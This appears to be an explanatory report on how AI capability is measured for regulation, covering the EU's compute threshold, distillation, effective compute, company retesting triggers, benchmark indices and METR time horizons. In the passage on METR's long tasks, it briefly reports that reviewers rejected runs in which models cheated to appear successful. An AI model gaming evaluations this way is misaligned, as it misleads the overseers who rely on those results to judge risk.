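The Commission's systemic-risk threshold applies to cumulative compute, which is all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Pretraining is usually the largest part, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count. So does the compute used to generate private training data with another model, including data the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

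Compute used to train an earlier model counts toward the total if the developer reuses that model's weights. In upcycling, a common way of making sparse models, a developer copies a trained dense model's feed-forward networks to create experts and then continues training, so the total includes the dense model's training compute. Meituan would also have to include the compute used to train the 14-layer model from which it built LongCat-Flash.

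The Commission ignores numerical precision when counting operations, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. It also counts repeated text the same as new text. In one of its examples, a developer trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts all 10 trillion tokens. Jha and colleagues found that repetition on that scale would damage a sparse model, so two models with the same compute could differ greatly in quality.

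The Commission also lets developers exclude other compute, such as that used to test the finished model, to run failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, or to train separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers can also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible training data, because they may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

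### Distillation

The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, even if the same company trained both.

Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text. It then trains a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and token, and training takes 6:

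| Step | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Writing a trillion tokens with the teacher | 8.1 × 10²³ | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Training the student | 2.7 × 10²³ | Yes |

The student's total training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of the EU threshold. The teacher's training, which partly benefits the student, took 35 times as much. Distillation can also be used with dense models, but a sparse student already needs little compute for its total size, and a strong teacher further reduces the training it needs to reason well. Nemotron-Cascade 2, with 3 billion active parameters, is one such student. Pretraining a model with that many active parameters would take only 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, even on 30 trillion tokens.

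Two practical reasons favour leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total. A company that distils another developer's closed model usually cannot know how much compute was used to train that model. Including the teacher's compute would also push every student of a large model over the threshold, even a tiny one trained only to sort emails. The drawback is that a student can inherit much of the teacher's ability while its counted compute is no higher than that of an ordinary small model.

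The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was meant to cover this case. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student in the table would have cost about $1.5 million, so a rule like this would not have covered it either.

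### Capability that training compute misses

Sparse models also gain more capability from each FLOP of training than dense models do. By the formula of Tian and colleagues, extrapolated far beyond their data, DeepSeek-V3's training was equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a dense model, close to what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks, yet the presumption of systemic risk applies only to Llama. Compute still has some use as an indicator, since it places both models far above a typical research model. But an 11-fold difference in compute between a sparse and a dense model may correspond to no difference in ability, or to a difference in the opposite direction.

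Compute used to answer questions does not count either. Longer reasoning more than doubled gpt-oss-20b's score on a mathematics competition, with no change in its training compute. The omission is hard to avoid, because the user often decides how long a model may reason and can choose differently for each question. A model's ability in use can therefore rise considerably after its developer has reported a final training figure. This is easier with sparse models, because their low running costs let a user buy more reasoning tokens for the same money.

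### The case for compute

Regulators have kept using compute despite these gaps because they can apply it before anyone can test the model. A developer must plan and reserve its chips, so it can estimate total compute before training starts. The European Commission expects developers to make that estimate before the main pretraining run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Before training, benchmark scores can only be forecast.

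*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines the approach for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The study helped inform the guidelines but is independent of the Commission's own position. It treats cumulative compute as a proxy for capability and discusses how authorities could verify both declared and undeclared training runs. It also calls for more clarity about how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold before it has to notify anyone.

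Verification is possible because large training runs are difficult to hide. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 10,000 H100 chips running for a month at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. Someone has to buy or rent those chips and supply them with power, which leaves records. An inspector can use these records to estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, without access to the model or knowledge of how many experts it has.

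Sparse designs make this estimate less exact. Sarkar and colleagues found that very sparse models use chips less efficiently, so an inspector who assumed the usual efficiency would overestimate their compute. Erben and colleagues note that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and call for standard methods. For example, a published parameter count can give the wrong estimate for looped models and for models with a varying number of active experts.

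Another argument for compute is that it tracks risk in general, even if it misclassifies some models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, presents training compute as an indicator of a model's loss, capabilities and risks. On this view, a threshold should serve as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. The Commission similarly calls compute an imperfect proxy, but values it because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can calculate fairly easily. Including some harmless models is a minor error, because further checks can clear them. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because its developer may never have to carry out those checks.

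### Whether the EU threshold should change

The AI Act allows errors to be corrected in both directions. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its capabilities do not "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards added to the model. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a changing level, so a model that met the definition at release may no longer meet it two years later. Meta could make this argument for Llama 3.1 405B, which recent models have far surpassed.

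The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. EU law could cover a highly capable sparse model with modest training compute this way, but the Commission would have to notice the model and assess it individually, whereas the compute presumption applies automatically.

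As training compute grows, a fixed threshold is likely to cover more models. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which makes the largest training runs ten times larger every 20 months. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They doubted that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would continue to cover so few.

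France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

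The threshold has not changed since. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives 10²⁵. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The reasons listed in the article include better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

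Of these reasons, growth in training compute supports raising the threshold, because an old threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Better algorithms, including sparse designs, support lowering it, because developers can reach a given ability with less compute. If the Commission adopted California's threshold of 10²⁶, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, and a model with DeepSeek-V3's active size would need 450 trillion training tokens to reach it. With a higher threshold, the Commission would therefore depend more on designating sparse models one by one.

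Either approach also requires reliable information. In November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders about this problem. They warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

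The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes a duty to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published such a list by early December 2026, and no designation of a model below 10²⁵ FLOP appears to be public.

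## Effective compute, which adjusts for better methods

Training compute overlooks improvements in method, so two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ widely in ability. Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A method's efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, compared with a reference method. A sparse design that needs a third as much compute as a dense one has a gain of 3. If a developer trains such a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a dense model would need to perform as well. Tian and colleagues' efficiency leverage is a gain of this kind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains that effective compute also covers improvements unrelated to sparsity, including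 better training data.

### Measuring the gain

To measure a gain, researchers train models with both methods at several budgets and fit a curve of loss against compute for each. These invented figures show how it works:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, dense | Loss, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.20 | 2.97 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.76 | 2.60 |
| 10²¹ | 2.45 | 2.34 |

With C for training compute, the dense losses lie on this curve:

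L = 1.7 + 1.5 × (C / 10¹⁹)^−0.15

The sparse model reaches a loss of 2.60 with 10²⁰ FLOP. Setting L to 2.60 in the dense formula gives C = 3 × 10²⁰, so the gain is 3. On a graph with compute along the bottom, the gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves. The other two rows also give a gain of about 3, although the difference in loss shrinks from 0.23 to 0.11.

Applying this gain to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP extrapolates it to a compute budget 3,000 times the largest in the table. The result is right only if the horizontal distance stays the same over that whole range.

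### Gains from improvements after training

Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by teaching them to use tools. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed expressing these improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. A researcher measures a model's score with and without the improvement, then estimates how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is that estimate divided by the compute used to train the original model.

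Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which often gave only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

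| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
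| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

A gain like InstructGPT's should not simply go into the formula for effective compute. Multiplying the model's training compute by 3,900 would greatly overstate most of its abilities. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such gains are often specific to one kind of task, whereas more pretraining tends to help with everything.

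Many people can afford an improvement that costs 0.1% as much as the original training, so a model may become more dangerous after its developer has tested it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a level of ability below the one considered hazardous.

### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI's best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used data on hundreds of published models to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3× a year.

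Later studies use broader measures of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from scores that combine many benchmarks. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of an index of general ability.

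Two other groups ran controlled experiments on small models: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

| Source | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Published models, pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (2× to 40×) | Time horizons |
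| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (2× to 50×) | Combined benchmark scores |
| MIRI | 60× | Least compute for each level of an index |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Small experiments |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | One researcher's judgement, including post-training |

The highest estimates depend on very few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Even MIRI's figure is an average that weights some levels of the index more than others, and Epoch AI lists the median as 16×.

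The statistical models have a different weakness. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress several times lower or substantially higher.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several estimates of 3× to 4× a year measure different things, although the numbers are similar. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. A sparse design can lower that price without lowering the cost of training by the same factor.

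OpenAI's sparse gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the dense GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. From this rough comparison, Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. The models also differ in data and post-training, so the comparison cannot show how much sparsity contributed.

### Where the gains come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of individual methods. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that was common in language models before the transformer, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The fitted curves were:

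- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067
- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Most of the smaller changes tested, such as better optimisers, gave gains below 2×, and these did not seem to grow with scale. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the changes gave a 7.9× gain over the LSTM at the smaller scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×.

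The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360× when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated typical budget for notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352×, and a better balance between parameters and training tokens accounts for 3.7×. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs, accounts for only 2.6×. On this view, much of the measured progress came from using a few methods at larger scale, and small developers gained far less from them than large ones.

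Gundlach and colleagues took a 2× gain for MoE models from other papers, without training any themselves, and assumed that it was the same at every scale. Because gains multiply, we use logarithms to calculate the MoE share of the total 3,360× gain. That share is log 2 / log 3,360, or about 9%, and their adjustment for overlap makes it somewhat smaller. But if Tian and colleagues are right that the advantage of sparse models grows with compute, a constant 2× is too low for modern sparse designs.

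The extrapolation is also very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is over 100,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% lowers the total gain from 3,360× to 485× or raises it to 35,860×, depending on the direction of the change.

The choice of reference method can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of MoE models trained with growing budgets. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers stays constant at 2×. A figure for effective compute therefore means little unless its publisher names the reference method.

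Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, which may be a larger source of progress. Patel and Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0× gain and the newest recipe a 3.7× gain. The combined gain was about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, well below the 44× expected from multiplying the two.

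Patel and Han caution that better data may help small models more than large ones. They also argue that methods such as MoE have helped mainly by making larger training budgets usable, a benefit that would not show up in gains measured at a small budget.

### When models have no common loss

The horizontal distance between two loss curves is meaningful only if both losses are measured on the same text. Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than training losses, because the models were trained on different datasets, some of which are easier to predict than others.

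Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem because it rewards a model for solving tasks rather than for predicting text, so its benefits may not appear in the loss at all. Researchers can avoid this problem too by measuring gains on benchmarks. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models made gains on tests such as GPQA and MATH equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute. But estimating how fast such training improves also requires knowing how much compute developers use for it, and they publish little about that.

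Measuring effective compute with benchmarks instead of loss makes the result depend on which benchmarks are used. Ling-mini-beta, for example, would have lower effective compute if measured only on difficult reasoning problems. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises the apparent gain more than it improves the model in ordinary use.

Distillation makes effective compute harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of more than 30× if we don't count the teacher's compute. Epoch AI points out that such a gain lets a developer reproduce existing abilities with less compute but, unlike a better training method, does not let it reach higher ones with its full compute budget.

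Effective compute calculated from a finished model's benchmark scores adds no independent evidence of the model's ability, because it only restates those scores. It is more useful before training, when a developer can measure the efficiency gain from better methods on small runs and multiply it by the planned compute to forecast how capable the model will be.

### Retesting triggers in company policies

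Some developers have used effective compute to decide when to repeat their safety tests. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one. Suppose the earlier model was dense and took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A sparse model with a gain of 3 would reach the threshold at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its effective compute would be three times that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule based on a fourfold increase in ordinary training compute would not apply until the sparse model's training compute reached 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

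The policy defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining on data such as code and science, but considered the best way to do this an open research question. It had no suitable measure for fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining, so six months of such improvements also triggered an assessment.

Anthropic had already loosened an earlier version of these rules. Its 2023 policy set the interval between tests at three months and called for a 6× buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its methods could not establish that buffer with confidence. The October 2024 version dropped the buffer. It also extended the interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for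 thorough testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, applies to internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

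Anthropic gives no specific reason in the policy's changelog for dropping the multiple. It writes more generally that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. A date-based schedule works even if nobody can measure effective compute. But a much more capable model may appear between reports, and Anthropic itself then judges whether the difference is significant.

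The policy's threshold for automated AI research uses a related idea. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for an "effective scaleup" of 9×. Doubling the speed would mean two such years of progress in one, for a scaleup of 81×. A model would reach the old fourfold trigger in under eight months at the normal rate and in under four at the doubled rate.

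In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

Outsiders can rarely check such a judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

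Even for an open-weight model, outsiders can usually estimate only the training compute. To measure the efficiency gain, they would also need the developer's data and training recipe, and enough chips to train a series of reference models.

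## Indices built from benchmark scores

A capability index combines a finished model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Researchers use training compute and effective compute, by contrast, to estimate a model's ability from how its developer trained it. Calculating the index requires no parameter counts, so sparse and dense models appear on the same scale.

### A few factors behind many scores

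A single number can represent many tests only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that they largely do in their paper on "observational scaling laws". They collected the scores of about 100 released models and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most across models. According to *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), three combinations accounted for 97% of the variation. These corresponded roughly to general ability, reasoning and programming, and rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

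Ruan and his co-authors assume that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these common abilities, but that the abilities predict other test scores the same way for every family. They used this assumption to forecast how well models would do as agents from their scores on simpler tests. On this view, a sparse design changes how much ability a developer gets per FLOP, but not how ability translates into scores. The assumption can only be approximately true, since sparse models in several experiments did better on facts than on reasoning.

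### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.97), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Raising the expected score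 from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of benchmark scores with many gaps, looking for values that make the actual scores likely. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 50% on one benchmark, while B scores 80% and model C 50% on another. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, A is about 14 points above B and B is about 14 points above C, so A is about 28 points above C. The second benchmark must also be about 14 points easier than the first, because B scores 80% on it and 50% on the first.

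Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about its ability.

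Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer versions of the first two have since taken the top places. Epoch AI also calculates indices for particular fields, and these can reverse the order. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but scores 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

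A single ability score describes test-takers less well when their strengths differ more. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers to the data. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score cannot rank people above these models on ARC-AGI and below them on GPQA, so the article uses four abilities.

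The size of a gap is also harder to interpret than its direction. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the statistical model's assumptions determine what counts as an equal step. Epoch AI agrees that single values mean nothing on their own, but maintains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also reports that a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

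### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to express ability in units that people can understand. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human working time, h for the model's time horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, the formula is:

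chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 2 hours and b is 0.9, it should complete 78% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 26 minutes.

METR uses the same kind of curve as Epoch AI but takes difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from models' scores. Human time is an imperfect substitute. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

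The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with a horizon of 2 hours succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

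Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate used the task set from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in which only 5 of the 31 long tasks have times measured on people and the other times are estimates. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

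In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with these tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week and horizons double every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons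 by 28% to 47%. Rejecting runs in which the model cheated lowers them, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours for this reason.

Horizons on ordinary work are much shorter. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted index scores into time horizons and compared them with companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. These results are a strong objection to forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of all work, but a weaker one to METR's measurements. METR already warns that its tasks are neater than real jobs, need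 little background knowledge and have answers that a program can check.

The November update included some tasks without such answers. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, though, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

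### A proposed test for EU law

Benchmarks could also show which models have the "high-impact capabilities" that bring the AI Act's strictest duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in another independent study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A developer would test its model in three steps and stop as soon as a score was too low:

1. Run MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices. A model below 65% does not have high-impact capabilities.
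2. Run GPQA Diamond and the hardest problems from MATH. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining tests and calculate an overall score. These tests are HumanEval and small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning engineering tasks.

The percentages are only illustrations. To get the weights for the overall score, Hobbhahn and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the results of 33 models on four of the tests. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation, and they took it as the measure of general ability:

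score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each test result is a number between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3's results are 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884, which give a score of 1.81, or 1.83 with unrounded coefficients. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which sets the cut-off at 0.99.

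This test would reverse the result of the EU's compute threshold for two well-known models. DeepSeek-V3 is below the compute threshold but well above the test's cut-off, while Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold but scored only 0.52, which is below the cut-off.

However, the results depend heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the cut-off were 2.79, the score of o1's preview version, DeepSeek-V3 would also fall below it, and only o3-mini among the other models would exceed it. The researchers recommend updating the tests and the cut-off every six months.

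The ranking changed little with fewer tests. Removing any one of the four left about 96% of model pairs in the same order, and keeping only two left at least 90% in the same order. But results near the cut-off can still be arbitrary. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers to the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would have put it above the cut-off.

An index also requires a trained model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues note that predicting a future model's abilities from scaling laws is still difficult. A benchmark test could therefore correct the compute threshold after training but could not give notice as early as the threshold does.

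### Eight open-weight models compared

The scores from Hobbhahn and colleagues can be used to compare how well total parameters, active parameters and training compute predict a benchmark index. The table lists eight open-weight models released between June and December 2024, ordered by score. The similar release dates matter because benchmark scores rise over time even among models of the same size.

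| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | 671B | 37B | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73B | 73B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71B | 71B | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 7.6B | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27B | 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | −0.45 |
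| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | 8.0B | 7.2 × 10²³ | −1.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2B | 9.2B | 4.4 × 10²³ | −1.93 |

*B = billion. Compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, with the developers' figures of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, 15 to 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1, and 13 and 8 trillion for the larger and smaller Gemma.*

Eight models form 28 pairs. Ranking the models by total parameters or by training compute puts 23 of the pairs in the right order, and ranking them by active parameters puts 20. Random guessing would order about 14 correctly.

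DeepSeek-V3 is the only sparse model in the table. For the seven dense models, total and active parameters are the same and order 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, while compute orders 19. The advantage of total parameters over active ones therefore comes from DeepSeek-V3 alone, and its high score could also be due to better data or training methods. Those can matter a lot, as Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than Gemma 2 27B, a model more than three times its size.

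Some of the scores are also doubtful. Gemma 2 9B solved only 22% of the HumanEval problems in these tests, while Gemma 2 27B solved 71%. If the 9B model had solved 60%, it would have overtaken Llama 3.1 8B, and total parameters would have ordered 24 pairs correctly, while compute would have ordered 22. Hobbhahn and colleagues present their data as a demonstration with many known failures. In one implausible result, the small and much older Llama 2 7B scored 73% on the hardest MATH problems, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57%.

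### Where benchmark scores mislead

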